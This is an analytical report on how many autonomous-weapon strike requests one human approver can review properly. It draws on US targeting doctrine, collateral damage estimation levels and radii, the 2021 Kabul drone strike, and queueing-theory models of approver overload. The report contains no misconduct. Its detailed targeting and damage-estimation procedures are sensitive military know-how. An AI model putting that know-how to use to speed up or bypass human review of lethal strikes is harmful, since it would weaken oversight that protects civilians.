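# How many weapon engagements can one person approve? Throughput limits on human authorization of autonomous systems

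## What it means for a person to approve an engagement

An engagement, in military usage, is the use of a weapon against a particular target, and armed forces normally want a person with the right authority to approve it first. For most of the history of air and missile warfare, people also searched for the targets, so targets came up no faster than people could find them. Uncrewed aircraft, boats and vehicles now carry sensors and software that pick out possible targets by themselves, and targeting software at headquarters does the same with satellite images and intercepted signals. A request is a proposal by a machine or targeting system to engage a particular target, and the approver is the person whose authorization it needs. The question is how many requests one approver can answer in an hour and still know what they are agreeing to.

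The number of autonomous systems is set to grow. On 30 September 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command for the whole US military. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* describes this as part of a shift from costly conventional weapons to cheaper autonomous ones. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the command should reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027, with a mission to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". If a person must still approve every strike, more machines mean more requests, and the approver has no more time to answer them.

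### From detection to release

*Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, opens with a fictional example of an approval. A naval intelligence officer is on a destroyer in the South China Sea when sensors detect a boat. Software combines satellite imagery, intercepted signals and records of habitual movement, and classifies the boat as a fast attack craft closing on an American carrier group. A recommendation to engage appears on the officer's console with a confidence score of 94 percent. She authorizes the strike, and the system logs her approval.

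First, a sensor detects a hull, a heat source or a radio emitter, and software begins to track it. The software then nominates the track as a target if it matches a description of what counts as one. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that military doctrine treats target selection as a gradual process in which staffs apply successive sets of criteria to a pool of candidates until a few remain. By the time a request reaches the approver, somebody has already decided which kinds of object to look for and what confidence level the software must reach before it nominates one. Whoever sets that threshold also controls, within limits, how many requests arrive.

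The approver then looks at the display, which is their only source of information about the target unless they have time to look elsewhere. The US Department of Defense's policy on this step, *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. It sets no minimum time for looking at a target.

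The approver can answer yes or no, or hold the request and ask for more information. If the approver doesn't answer, what happens depends on how the system is set up. After a yes, the weapon proceeds, and sometimes it can't be recalled. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian drone raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the final target groups on their screens, but the drones could carry on after losing the radio link, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). Under the directive, a weapon must break off or get further input from an operator if it cannot finish the engagement within the time and area its operators intended. Asking for that input amounts to a second request about the same target, which takes more of the approver's time.

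Depending on the weapon and the situation, the approver may be the operator of a single drone, a targeting officer who reviews nominations at a headquarters, or a commander with the authority to strike. A military lawyer often advises but usually cannot authorize an engagement. When several of these people must review the same request, the busiest one limits how quickly it can be approved. In deliberate targeting, staffs plan strikes on known targets in advance and can take days to check them. Dynamic targeting covers targets that are found, or that change, too late for the planned cycle, so the checks must be finished before the opportunity to strike passes.

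Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Sari divides that duty into gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding the object's legal status, and making sure it is the right object. The officer on the destroyer has time to read the score but not to judge its reliability, which would mean asking what the remaining six percent represents and whether the software was ever trained on this class of hull seen from this angle. She also has no time to make sure she has the right object by checking that the intercepted radio signal comes from the boat in the picture.

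Soldiers have names for parts of this work. Positive identification means reasonable certainty, under the rules of engagement, that the object is a lawful military target. Collateral damage estimation is a procedure for predicting the civilian harm from using a given weapon on a given target.

A considered approval is one given after checking the facts on which the strike's lawfulness depends, by someone who could still realistically refuse. Seeing only a number does not count as checking. Rubber-stamping is giving approval that hardly depends on whether the request is valid, where an invalid request is one that a fully informed reviewer would refuse. An advocate invented the story, so it is not evidence of how often any of this happens. It does show why a log of approvals reveals little about whether they were considered, since the entry would look the same if she had spent twenty minutes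 examining the boat.

### Consent, exception and activation

Under approval by consent, the weapon fires only if the person says yes. Academic writers call this a human "in the loop", and Just Security roughly equates it with the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only the targets or target groups that an operator has selected. The machine may still find and track candidate targets, bring them to the operator's attention, time the shot and guide the weapon to its target.

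Under approval by exception, the weapon fires unless the person vetoes the engagement in time. This is the human "on the loop", close to what the US Department of Defense calls an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. The department classifies such weapons as autonomous because, once activated, they can select and engage targets without further input.

With activation alone, a person turns the weapon on, usually with limits on area, time and target type, and the weapon then selects particular targets without requesting approval. The Phalanx gun, which US warships have carried since 1980 against incoming missiles and aircraft, can search, track, fire and check the result without operator input during the engagement. A more recent but less certain example is the V2U, a Russian attack drone that finds and strikes targets without an operator, according to Ukrainian intelligence. Lawyers disagree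 about whether the person who activates such a weapon can fulfil the duty to verify targets in advance.

Hardware does not determine which of these arrangements applies. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as able to run a whole mission under the supervision of an operator on the loop. But according to Just Security, its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final decision on each target. If the company's account is accurate, the drones could work by exception but work by consent because their users choose to run them that way. Users could presumably switch to working by exception if requests began to pile up.

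Official statements blur the differences. Directive 3000.09 does not require a human operator in the loop, although a Defense Department official told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive one has always been there. The directive requires senior review for weapons that select their own targets, and it exempts some supervised weapons, including those that defend crewed bases and ships against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A saturation attack sends more threats at once than the defence can handle one by one, so the exemption was evidently written for cases where waiting for a person's approval would be too slow.

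One approval can also cover more than one strike. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. According to Just Security, it is unclear how tightly bound such a group must be, although the directive's glossary rules out a general class of targets or a model of tank. The same article describes a harder case, in which the formation scatters during the twenty minutes before a drone swarm arrives, and it is unclear whether the original approval lets the swarm hunt the tanks one at a time. If it does, the approver's time limits the number of groups but does little to limit the number of strikes.

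### The official wording, and whether it changed in 2026

The United States requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase has no formal definition. American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the setting.

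International debate more often uses the phrase "meaningful human control", a contested standard under which people must keep real, informed influence over the use of force. It also lacks an agreed definition. Britain's defence ministry, as quoted by the Australian Army website The Cove, seeks such control through "context-appropriate human involvement".

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to issue an updated directive and ordered a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. The deadline was 3 September, but as of early December the Pentagon does not appear to have published an update, so the January 2023 version is the latest public one. The Pentagon may have revised the directive without publishing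 the new text, and the memorandum also called for a classified annex.

The order drew objections within days. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth on 12 June, asking what would guard against an update that reduced human judgment over force. A Senate committee put the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into its draft of the annual defence bill, along with requirements for supervision, means of intervention and records of how a system selected its targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

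### Why only consent limits the number of strikes

Suppose that five drones each send the same approver two requests an hour. The request rate, meaning the number of requests that reach the approver per hour, is ten. Assume also that the review time for a proper check, from opening a request to answering it, is four minutes. The approver then spends forty minutes of each hour reviewing requests. The share of time spent on reviews, here two thirds, is the utilization, and it equals the request rate multiplied by the average review time.

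Even when requests fill only two thirds of an approver's time, some can be approved too late because they arrive at uneven intervals. The engagement window is the time between a request and the moment when the target can no longer be struck or the strike no longer helps. If a request with a ten-minute window arrives just behind two others, and each takes four minutes to review, the approver finishes the third after twelve minutes, when the target has already gone.

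If the fleet doubles to ten drones, the approver receives twenty requests an hour. At four minutes each, these take eighty minutes to check, a utilization of 133 percent. The approver can check at most fifteen, so at least five requests an hour go unchecked.

Under approval by consent, those five requests lapse, and the approver can authorize at most fifteen an hour, however many drones are in the air. This limit can endanger friendly troops, because one of the lapsed requests may have concerned a launcher about to fire on them. Under approval by exception, the same five go ahead if the time for objecting runs out before the approver reaches them. If the fleet doubles again, there are forty requests. The approver still checks fifteen, and the other twenty-five become strikes that nobody has examined. Under exception, then, a shortage of the approver's time leads to unexamined strikes instead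 of fewer strikes. With activation alone, there are no requests to count, and a person's time limits only how many weapons they can switch on with care.

Requiring consent does not guarantee a careful review, because an approver can handle twenty requests an hour by spending three minutes on each, or forty by spending ninety seconds. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the law to require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation and a lethal engagement, with exceptions for defences against incoming munitions. The group argues that merely scanning the recommendation can satisfy the present directive. Its five-second figure comes mostly from studies of how quickly drivers grasp a scene when taking back control from automated cars. Verifying a military target is a different task, and the group calls five seconds a minimum. At that pace, one person could approve 720 engagements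 an hour, and each would still have a human in the loop.

Requiring consent therefore strictly limits the number of answers an approver can give. The limit on considered answers is far lower, and it holds only as long as the approver refuses to hurry. An armed force can add approvers, but the directive obliges the services to certify that operators are trained to exercise appropriate judgment, which takes longer than buying another drone. The number of considered approvals each approver can give in an hour depends primarily on how many minutes a proper check takes.

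## How long one considered approval takes

A considered approval needs sound answers to six questions. Is the object what the request claims it is? Which civilians live, work or pass nearby? How many of them would the weapon harm? Would another weapon, or another way of using the same one, harm fewer? Do the rules of engagement and the law allow the strike? Is all of this still true at the moment of release? Analysts, weapons specialists and lawyers usually do much of the work of answering these questions, and software does a growing part. But the approver still has to check the answers before relying on them, and that takes time.

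Staff can answer some of the questions behind an approval months before anyone requests a strike. They can write the rules of engagement, list the hospitals that forces may not hit, and calculate how far fragments fly from each type of bomb. Other answers can change within minutes, such as whether a bus has just stopped beside the launcher. How long an approval takes therefore depends heavily on how much of the work was done before the request arrived, and armed forces use separate procedures for strikes prepared in advance and strikes that were not.

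### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

*Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), a paper from the British think tank RUSI, says that preparation for a deliberate strike often starts days or weeks ahead. The US manual on joint targeting, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), divides the work into six phases. The commander sets objectives and guidance. Staff then develop and rank targets, and work out what each available weapon would do to them and their surroundings. The commander approves a list and assigns forces, units plan and fly the missions, and analysts assess the results.

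Four of those phases are over by the time an approver receives a request to release a weapon on a planned target. The approver mostly confirms earlier decisions, although sometimes they can't be confirmed and the mission changes or stops. Under the manual, intelligence agencies should also get another chance to object if considerable time has passed since staff validated the target.

Dynamic targeting usually takes place within the current 24-hour period of operations. Staff knew about some of the targets but had not scheduled them, and did not expect the others. Most requests from patrolling drones will presumably be dynamic, since the drone finds the object shortly before it sends the request.

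For the most urgent targets, the manual advises doing as much of the coordination and decision-making as possible in advance. A commander can decide beforehand which kinds of target deserve priority, how much risk to civilians is acceptable, and who may approve an attack. During a major campaign, for example, a commander might accept more risk to civilians in order to hit a chemical weapon quickly. The approver then has to establish only that the particular object fits what was decided.

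Current review practices come from wars with few requests for approval. Tollast and colleagues write that a counter-terrorism force might carry out a planned operation once every few weeks and dynamic strikes several times a day. At that pace, ministers and senior officials could follow sensitive cases closely. They could not do so with hundreds of targets a day, and Tollast and colleagues expect authority over most strikes to pass to mid-level or even junior commanders. This would add approvers, but they would have smaller staffs to help them check each decision.

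### Find, fix, track, target, engage, assess

American doctrine breaks a dynamic strike into six steps, abbreviated F2T2EA. In the find step, a sensor detects something that might be a target. Staff can pursue it at once, pass it to the planners, keep watching, discard it, or put it on the no-strike list. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that an aircraft with both sensors and weapons may complete find and fix almost together and then need only a "much abbreviated coordination and approval process". An armed drone that nominates its own targets fits that description, so the doctrine already allows shorter approvals for the machines likely to send the most requests.

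The fix step produces a precise location, a positive identification and an estimate of how long the target will stay vulnerable. That estimate sets the engagement window. The manual defines positive identification as the result of observing and analysing a target's characteristics, for instance by sight, by its electronic emissions or by friend-or-foe signals. These methods work best on things that look or sound military. They can show that a truck carries a rocket launcher but are much weaker at showing why somebody is driving an ordinary car.

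Identification can also stall while staff wait for a sensor. Tollast and colleagues point out that radio direction-finding loses accuracy at long range and that an enemy can transmit false signals, so a targeting cell will usually want a camera or radar image as well unless the target is remote. In a large war, many cells would want the same sensors. A request could then spend most of its time waiting for an image, and the approver could do nothing useful about the delay.

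Allies place the identification check at different points. In a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine (2016), Italy maintained that forces acquire positive identification during mission execution only in dynamic targeting. American analysts identify the target during target development and again before the engagement. The American practice takes an approver more time on planned targets, but it catches cases where a headquarters has moved since the first check.

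During the track step, sensors follow the target. If they lose it, staff probably have to repeat the fix step and may have to start again from the find step. For example, a drone might follow a van into a covered market and see a similar van leave ten minutes later. The approver then can't be sure that what they had established about the first van applies to the second.

Most of the approver's questions arise in the target step. Operations staff check the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war, the rules of engagement and the lists of restricted sites. They make sure no friendly forces are in the way, choose a weapon, estimate the collateral damage and present the options to whoever decides. According to the manual, this step can take a long time because it has many requirements, so staff may begin parts of it before earlier steps are finished.

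In the engage step, the order goes to the unit or weapon, and the people in control keep watching for changes that might affect the decision. The assess step is a first look at the result. If it leads to a recommendation to strike again, the approver has a new request to answer.

According to the manual, find, fix, track and assess mainly use sensor time, while target and engage mainly use labour, forces and decisions. More drones should therefore speed up the first group but do little for the second, which includes the approver's work.

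### What a collateral damage estimate involves

The fullest public account of the American method is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). A course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) cites a newer edition, dated 31 July 2024, so details may have changed. The method applied to drones from early on. In a letter that Manes (2010) filed in court, a Defense Department lawyer wrote that the military generally treats weapons fired by drones like those fired by other aircraft.

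A collateral damage estimate starts from positive identification of the target and stops if there is none. The analyst then looks up the collateral effects radius, the distance from the target within which the weapon poses more than an accepted risk. If no civilians or civilian objects are within that radius, the result is "low" and the analyst can stop. If any are, the result is "high" and the analyst goes on to the next of five levels, where stricter conditions on the weapon make the radius smaller.

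Level 1 uses a single radius wide enough for nearly every non-nuclear weapon in the American inventory. The analyst outlines the target, identifies everything protected within that radius, and checks for chemical or environmental hazards and for buildings with both military and civilian uses. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this the most important and complex level because all the others depend on its findings. Level 2 assumes a precision-guided weapon. Level 3 accounts for the particular weapon and its fuze, and covers unguided bombs and artillery as well.

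For these three levels, the accepted risk is a less than 10 percent chance of seriously wounding an unprotected person standing on open ground in a summer-weight uniform. Level 4 instead limits structural damage to neighbouring buildings to less than one percent. For guided bombs, it requires a fuze that delays the explosion until the bomb is underground or inside the target building. Level 5 applies when civilians remain at risk despite these measures. The analyst estimates expected casualties from tables of daytime and night-time population density.

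In a slide presentation on targeting by Van Hoofstat (2017), the radius to search for civilians falls from 500 metres at level 1 to 200 at level 2, 100 at level 3 and 20 at level 4, which shrinks the area by a factor of 625. Another slide describes a headquarters in Libya that had reached level 5, with figures of 250 for day and 12 for night, which are apparently casualty estimates. According to the slide, only a night attack was allowed, so an approver who received the request at dusk would need to know exactly when the bomb would land.

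A low level supports a strike under that level's conditions, but the operation's rules of engagement determine which commander can authorize it. In the 2015 edition, a target became "5-High" when expected casualties exceeded a cut-off number in those rules, and every such target counted as sensitive. Under the joint targeting manual, targets that exceed a regional command's criteria for sensitive targets go to the defense secretary or the President. The manual also rules out deciding by casualty numbers alone.

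The United States removed the cut-off number from its military doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch argued there that without such a number, or something similar, nothing forces commanders to discuss how many civilian deaths they would accept. If she is right, the change may have shortened some approvals by letting commanders skip that discussion.

Even a careful estimate leaves out people whose presence nobody could predict, such as pedestrians and people in passing cars, and secondary explosions from ammunition or fuel at the target. The approver, or someone watching for the approver, has to check for unexpected people just before release. Buildings change more slowly, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), an earlier edition, allowed commands to use imagery up to 90 days old, or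 180 days old if nothing suggested that the area had changed.

Urgent targets can be assessed with a shorter procedure called field collateral damage estimation. A forward observer, an aircrew member or a soldier directing air strikes from the ground typically makes the estimate and usually reports it by voice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe this as a degraded mode that can increase risk, and they want a certified analyst somewhere in the approval chain. They do not normally authorize level 4 analysis in the field, so a target close to houses may need the formal procedure just when time is shortest. The US Field Artillery Association's *The Emergence of Armed Drones and Today’s Collateral Damage Problem* attributes the difficulty to the method having been designed for buildings and other stationary targets that satellite images could identify reliably.

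### Published times, from weeks to minutes

Public sources give few figures for how long any of these checks takes. The general guidance in the 2015 instruction has a trained analyst "quickly produce an estimate" but gives no time in minutes. The American services restrict distribution of their joint manual of dynamic targeting procedures, ALSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022). Analysts qualify in five training days, with twelve hours of practical exercises, so the basic method is evidently not very elaborate, but the length of the training is weak evidence of how long a hard case takes.

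The number of levels an estimate goes through probably affects how long it takes more than the analyst's speed does. An estimate for a rocket launcher alone in a desert can end at level 1, while one for the same launcher in a suburb may need all five levels and a more senior approver. A single average time per estimate would hide that difference.

Published timescales for whole strikes vary widely. Planned targets get days or weeks of preparation, while dynamic targets are handled within roughly a day. Stutz described for the US Air Force how a team at the air operations centre handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The team first estimated the likely harm to civilians, then looked for a weapon or an angle of attack that would reduce it. Stutz doesn't give a duration for this work. Tollast and colleagues describe a much faster possibility, in which a drone investigates a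 satellite detection and sends coordinates straight to an artillery unit within seconds. Nobody would approve that strike individually, so it is not evidence that a person can approve one in seconds.

One American strike has an unusually detailed public timeline, because it killed the wrong people and the Air Force's inspector general investigated it.

### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

In late August 2021, a strike cell in Qatar, a team that finds targets and directs strikes on them from a distance, was assigned to stop further attacks on the American evacuation through Kabul airport. An attack there had killed 13 Americans three days before the cell's strike. Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* recounts that the cell mistook an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, for a threat and followed his car around the city. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the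 surveillance lasted eight hours, and the cell made a series of assumptions during it.

The car was a white Toyota Corolla, and Ahmadi worked for an American humanitarian organization. Stars and Stripes (2021) reported that the operators believed the car held Islamic State fighters and explosives. They launched the strike when the car was in a residential compound, killing Ahmadi and nine others, seven of them children. The list of the dead published by CIVIC, a group that works to protect civilians in war, includes two three-year-olds and a two-year-old.

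US Central Command reviewed the strike first. The defense secretary then ordered a second review by Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, who was outside that chain of command. Over 45 days, he interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved. He found no violation of the law of war and no criminal negligence, and called the strike "an honest mistake". The Pentagon published a short summary but kept the full report classified, so outsiders cannot check how he weighed the evidence.

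Said blamed execution errors, confirmation bias (the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes) and communication breakdowns. He told reporters that the failures added up to an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people, as quoted in Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021). The additional reviewers had not added independent checks, presumably because they were working from the same mistaken starting point.

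The last check failed too. Video from two minutes before the launch showed a child in the compound, but nobody noticed at the time, CBS News reported. Said's team spotted the child afterwards, when it could replay the footage.

Eight hours is much longer than most approvers of a dynamic strike can expect, and the cell still got the first question wrong. A camera can identify a white Corolla almost at once, but it can't directly show whether the driver works for an aid organization. Watching him make more stops doesn't settle that if the people watching already suspect him and find each stop suspicious. To learn more, the cell needed a different kind of information, or someone willing to argue that he was innocent.

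Said gave time more weight than this suggests. He pointed out that he had weeks to study the data while the strike cell had hours, according to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*. But he also knew from the start that the strike had killed civilians, which makes missed clues far easier to find, so his comparison can't show how much extra time alone would have helped.

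He also urged reporters not to generalize from a "very unique" strike carried out quickly and under threat. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* disagrees, arguing that his account raises questions about the methods behind the whole drone programme. The strike shows that a long review can still end in misidentification, so a minimum review time would not guarantee a considered approval. One case cannot establish how often such errors happen.

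### A time budget for one dynamic request

Working out how many requests an approver can take still requires a rough estimate of review time. The table gives the minutes that each check might need if one approver did them all personally, with the video, maps, weapons tables and rules already open. The list of checks comes from American doctrine, but almost all of the times are assumptions. Only the two minutes for the last look are tied to a published event. They would let an approver replay the stretch of video in which the child appeared in Kabul.

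| Check | Low | Middle | High | Middle, with machine preparation | Basis for the minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive identification | 1 | 5 | 20 | 2 | Assumed |
| Pattern of life and civilian presence | 1 | 5 | 30 | 2 | Assumed |
| Collateral damage estimation | 0.5 | 4 | 15 | 1 | Assumed |
| Weapon choice | 0 | 2 | 5 | 1 | Assumed |
| Rules of engagement and legal review | 0.5 | 3 | 15 | 2 | Assumed |
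| Confirmation that nothing has changed | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 | Middle values from Kabul, the others assumed |
| **Total minutes** | **4** | **21** | **90** | **10** | Sum |

The low column describes an easy case. A rocket launcher of a known type stands in open country, the damage estimate ends at level 1, and the drone carries only one kind of weapon, so there is no weapon choice to make. The total matches the earlier example of ten drones, which had a limit of fifteen requests an hour.

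In the middle column, the target is a military vehicle near a few buildings. The approver compares two sources of information, looks for people in and around the buildings, and works through two or three levels of the damage estimate. Each approval takes 21 minutes, so the approver finishes fewer than three an hour.

The high column is for a civilian-looking vehicle or a house in a town. The approver needs to know who uses the place, the estimate goes to level 5, and a lawyer has substantive questions. Ninety minutes is less than a fifth of the time the cell in Qatar spent watching Ahmadi. The two figures measure different things, since a surveillance team can watch for hours before anyone sends the approver a request, but the approver then depends on the team's interpretation of what it saw. The column also excludes the wait if the case has to go up to the defense secretary or the President.

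Splitting the work among several people shortens the middle case from 21 minutes to 16, even if handovers take no time. One person can look for civilians while another identifies the target, but most of the other checks have to be done in sequence. Under the 2015 instruction, an analyst needs an identified target before estimating damage. A legal judgment about excessive harm requires both that estimate and the choice of weapon, and the last look has to follow all the other checks.

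These totals leave out interruptions, fatigue and the wait behind earlier requests, all of which reduce the number of requests one person can handle. They also apply only when the evidence exists. If the only available camera is pointed elsewhere, the approver should hold or refuse the request, however much time is left.

### What machine preparation saves, and what trusting it costs

Software can shorten the checks that are mostly retrieving information and calculating. It can bring up earlier images of the location, compare it with the no-strike list, draw the damage circles and propose a weapon. The Joint Chiefs of Staff designed their estimation method to work with or without an automated tool, so much of the calculation is already standardized. In the table's middle case, preparation by software cuts the damage estimate from four minutes to one and the whole review from 21 minutes to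 ten. The approver can then answer six requests an hour.

Much of the preparation can happen long before the request. Tollast and colleagues credit decades of accumulated data for the pace of the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. Stored data makes a request quicker to assemble, but it can be out of date, which makes it easier to mistakenly approve a strike on an address whose occupants or use have changed.

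Preparation does not shorten the last look in the table, which stays at two minutes. Software could flag a person who walks into view, and such an alert might have helped in Kabul, but the approver would still have to look at the picture and decide what the alert meant. Preparation also does not remove the need to judge whether the expected harm is excessive, because that depends on the military value of the target as well as the number of casualties. *Collateral Damage Assessment Model for AI System Target Engagement in Military Operations* (2025), a proposal for assessing such harm, acknowledges that using AI in target selection and damage assessment makes compliance with the law more complex and uncertain.

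The ten-minute figure holds only if the approver checks the prepared answers against the evidence. To check the identification, the approver has to look at the images and signals and consider what else the object could be. To check the damage estimate, the approver has to ask which buildings the software counted and how old its pictures are. The method may also contain errors that no approver could spot from one request, and a faster tool would repeat them more often. Defense Daily reported on the possibility that the American method systematically overestimates civilian harm in some cases and underestimates it in others.

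There may also be fewer people left to catch mistakes. According to Tollast and colleagues, integrated targeting software reduces the number of staff a headquarters needs. They also quote British defence slides from March 2026 that set out the principle "automation by default, human by exception". If a force uses the saved time to cut staff or send more requests, the approver gets less help with each request and no more time to consider it.

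An approver could cut the time from ten minutes to four by accepting the software's answers on identification, civilian presence, damage and weapon choice, and checking only the law and the last two minutes of video. But the approver would then no longer check the target's identity, and most collateral damage incidents result from misidentifying the target, according to a footnote in the Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction.

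The remaining checks would not catch a mistaken identification, because they are made on the assumption that the identification is correct. A lawyer who believes that a car is full of explosives may correctly conclude, given that belief, that destroying it justifies the risk to the neighbours. The damage circle can be the right size even if the person at its centre is an aid worker. An approver who trusts the prepared part gets through fifteen requests an hour instead of six, but all fifteen approvals depend on the software having identified the target correctly.

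## Calculating how many requests one person can handle

Suppose twenty drones share one approver. Each drone sends three requests an hour, and a review takes two minutes on average. The approver has to reach each request and finish reviewing it within a five-minute engagement window. These numbers are invented, and two minutes is optimistic because it is half the time assumed earlier for the easiest dynamic request.

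The drones send sixty requests an hour, but an approver who never pauses can review only thirty. One person could serve at most ten drones, and only if requests arrived exactly two minutes apart. Because requests arrive irregularly, if the approver may miss no more than one in ten, the limit falls to about five drones when every review takes the same time. It can fall below one drone when review times vary a lot.

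### Request rate and utilization

The request rate is the number of vehicles times the number of requests each one sends per hour. As before, multiplying this rate by the average review time gives the utilization. Sixty requests an hour at two minutes each make 120 minutes of work per hour, or 200 percent utilization.

The number of vehicles matters only because of the requests they send. Saephan and Sadler (2025), in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, studied one pilot supervising several air taxis by radio. They cite a NASA working group's suggestion that workload depends on the number of exceptions that need a person rather than the number of aircraft. A drone might send no requests all day over empty desert but three in a minute over a town.

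Invalid requests count fully toward the workload, because the approver has to review a request to find out that it is invalid. If two of every three requests are false alarms, the twenty drones send forty false alarms an hour. Reviewing those takes eighty minutes, so the approver would be overloaded even without any valid requests.

Above 100 percent utilization, the backlog keeps growing. If sixty requests arrive each hour and one person handles thirty, thirty are waiting after the first hour, and the next one would wait another hour. This applies Little's law, by which the average delay equals the backlog divided by the rate at which work gets done. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output in fields where errors are costly, uses the same law to argue for a fixed cap on reviewers' total hours. With a cap, an institution has to decide openly which submissions to review, instead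 of letting the quality of every review decline unnoticed.

### How long a request waits

Requests also wait when utilization is below 100 percent. The usual starting assumption is that requests arrive at random, so one is equally likely to come at any moment, whatever came before. Saephan and Sadler defend this assumption for fleets. Each aircraft needs attention at predictable points on its route, but the combined requests from many aircraft at different points are close to random. Random arrivals still bunch together, because short gaps between them are more common than long ones (Bocquet, 2005, *Queueing Theory with Reneging*, an Australian defence review).

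The simplest model of a queue has the technical name M/M/1. It assumes random arrivals, one approver who takes requests in order, and review times that follow an exponential distribution, in which many reviews are very short and a few are very long. With an average of two minutes, 22 percent of reviews finish within thirty seconds and 8 percent take more than five minutes. The average wait before a review begins is

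average wait = U ÷ (1 − U) × S

where U is utilization and S is the average review time. Seven drones send 21 requests an hour, which makes U 70 percent and the average wait 4.7 minutes. Nine drones send 27, which makes U 90 percent and the average wait 18 minutes. Two more drones almost quadruple the wait because the approver's spare time, which is the only time for catching up, shrinks from 30 percent of the hour to 10.

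The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, from the early 1930s, drops the assumption about review times:

average wait = U ÷ (1 − U) × (1 + c²) ÷ 2 × S

Here c is the standard deviation of the review times divided by their average. If every review takes exactly two minutes, c is zero and the wait is half as long as in the simplest model. If review times are exponentially distributed, c is one and the two formulas agree. Variation lengthens the queue because one long review delays every request behind it, and a new request is more likely to arrive during a long review than during a short one.

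Real review times may not fit either case. The radio calls that Saephan and Sadler timed for a pilot with four aircraft lasted 14.6 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 5.8 seconds, so c was 0.4. They modelled the call lengths as exponential, which overstates the average wait by roughly 70 percent according to the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula. But those calls followed a script, and the time needed to check targets probably varies much more. If 70 percent of requests are easy and take 4 minutes, 25 percent are middling and take 21, and 5 percent are hard and take 90, using the times assumed earlier, then c is about 1.5. The average wait is then two thirds longer than the exponential model predicts for the same average review time and utilization.

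### How many requests miss the window

Many requests can miss the window even when the average wait looks acceptable. With seven drones and reviews of exactly two minutes, the average request waits 2.3 minutes and gets an answer after 4.3 minutes, well within the window, but about 29 percent of answers come too late.

With fixed reviews, a new request is late if more than three minutes of work lie ahead of it. A single review in progress never causes that. One in progress and one waiting do, unless the first has a minute or less to run. Bocquet gives the general formula for the distribution of waits, and for a window two and a half times as long as a review it reduces to

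share in time = (1 − U) × (e^(1.5U) − 0.5U × e^(0.5U))

where e is about 2.718. At 70 percent utilization the result is 0.71. For exponential review times the formula is simpler:

share late = e^(−(1 − U) × W ÷ S)

where W is the window. With seven drones, the exponent is −0.75 and 47 percent are late.

| Drones | Requests per hour | Utilization | Average wait, fixed reviews (minutes) | Late, fixed reviews | Average wait, exponential reviews (minutes) | Late, exponential reviews |
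|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10% | 0.1 | 0.2% | 0.2 | 11% |
| 3 | 9 | 30% | 0.4 | 2% | 0.9 | 17% |
| 5 | 15 | 50% | 1.0 | 10% | 2.0 | 29% |
| 7 | 21 | 70% | 2.3 | 29% | 4.7 | 47% |
| 9 | 27 | 90% | 9.0 | 68% | 18.0 | 78% |

If a commander will accept that one request in ten misses the window, one person can handle about 15 requests an hour, or five drones, when every review takes the same time. When review times are exponentially distributed, the limit falls to 2.4 requests an hour, which is less than one drone sends. The limit is this low mainly because 8 percent of those reviews take longer than five minutes by themselves. These requests miss the window even when no other request is ahead of them, which leaves only two percentage points for misses caused by queueing.

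Most approvers can probably handle somewhere between 2.4 and 15 requests an hour. *Queueing Problems with Solutions* gives a rule of thumb that 90 percent of requests are finished within the average total time plus 1.3 standard deviations. For fixed reviews at 15 requests an hour, the rule gives 4.99 minutes, close to the exact result. For reviews that average two minutes with a standard deviation of one minute, it allows about 11 requests an hour, little more than a third of the 30 that the approver could finish on average.

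Average capacity is therefore the wrong number to plan with. It also doesn't account for the window. If the window shrinks from five minutes to three, the approver can still finish thirty reviews an hour, but with seven drones and reviews of fixed length, the share of reviews finished late rises from 29 to 57 percent.

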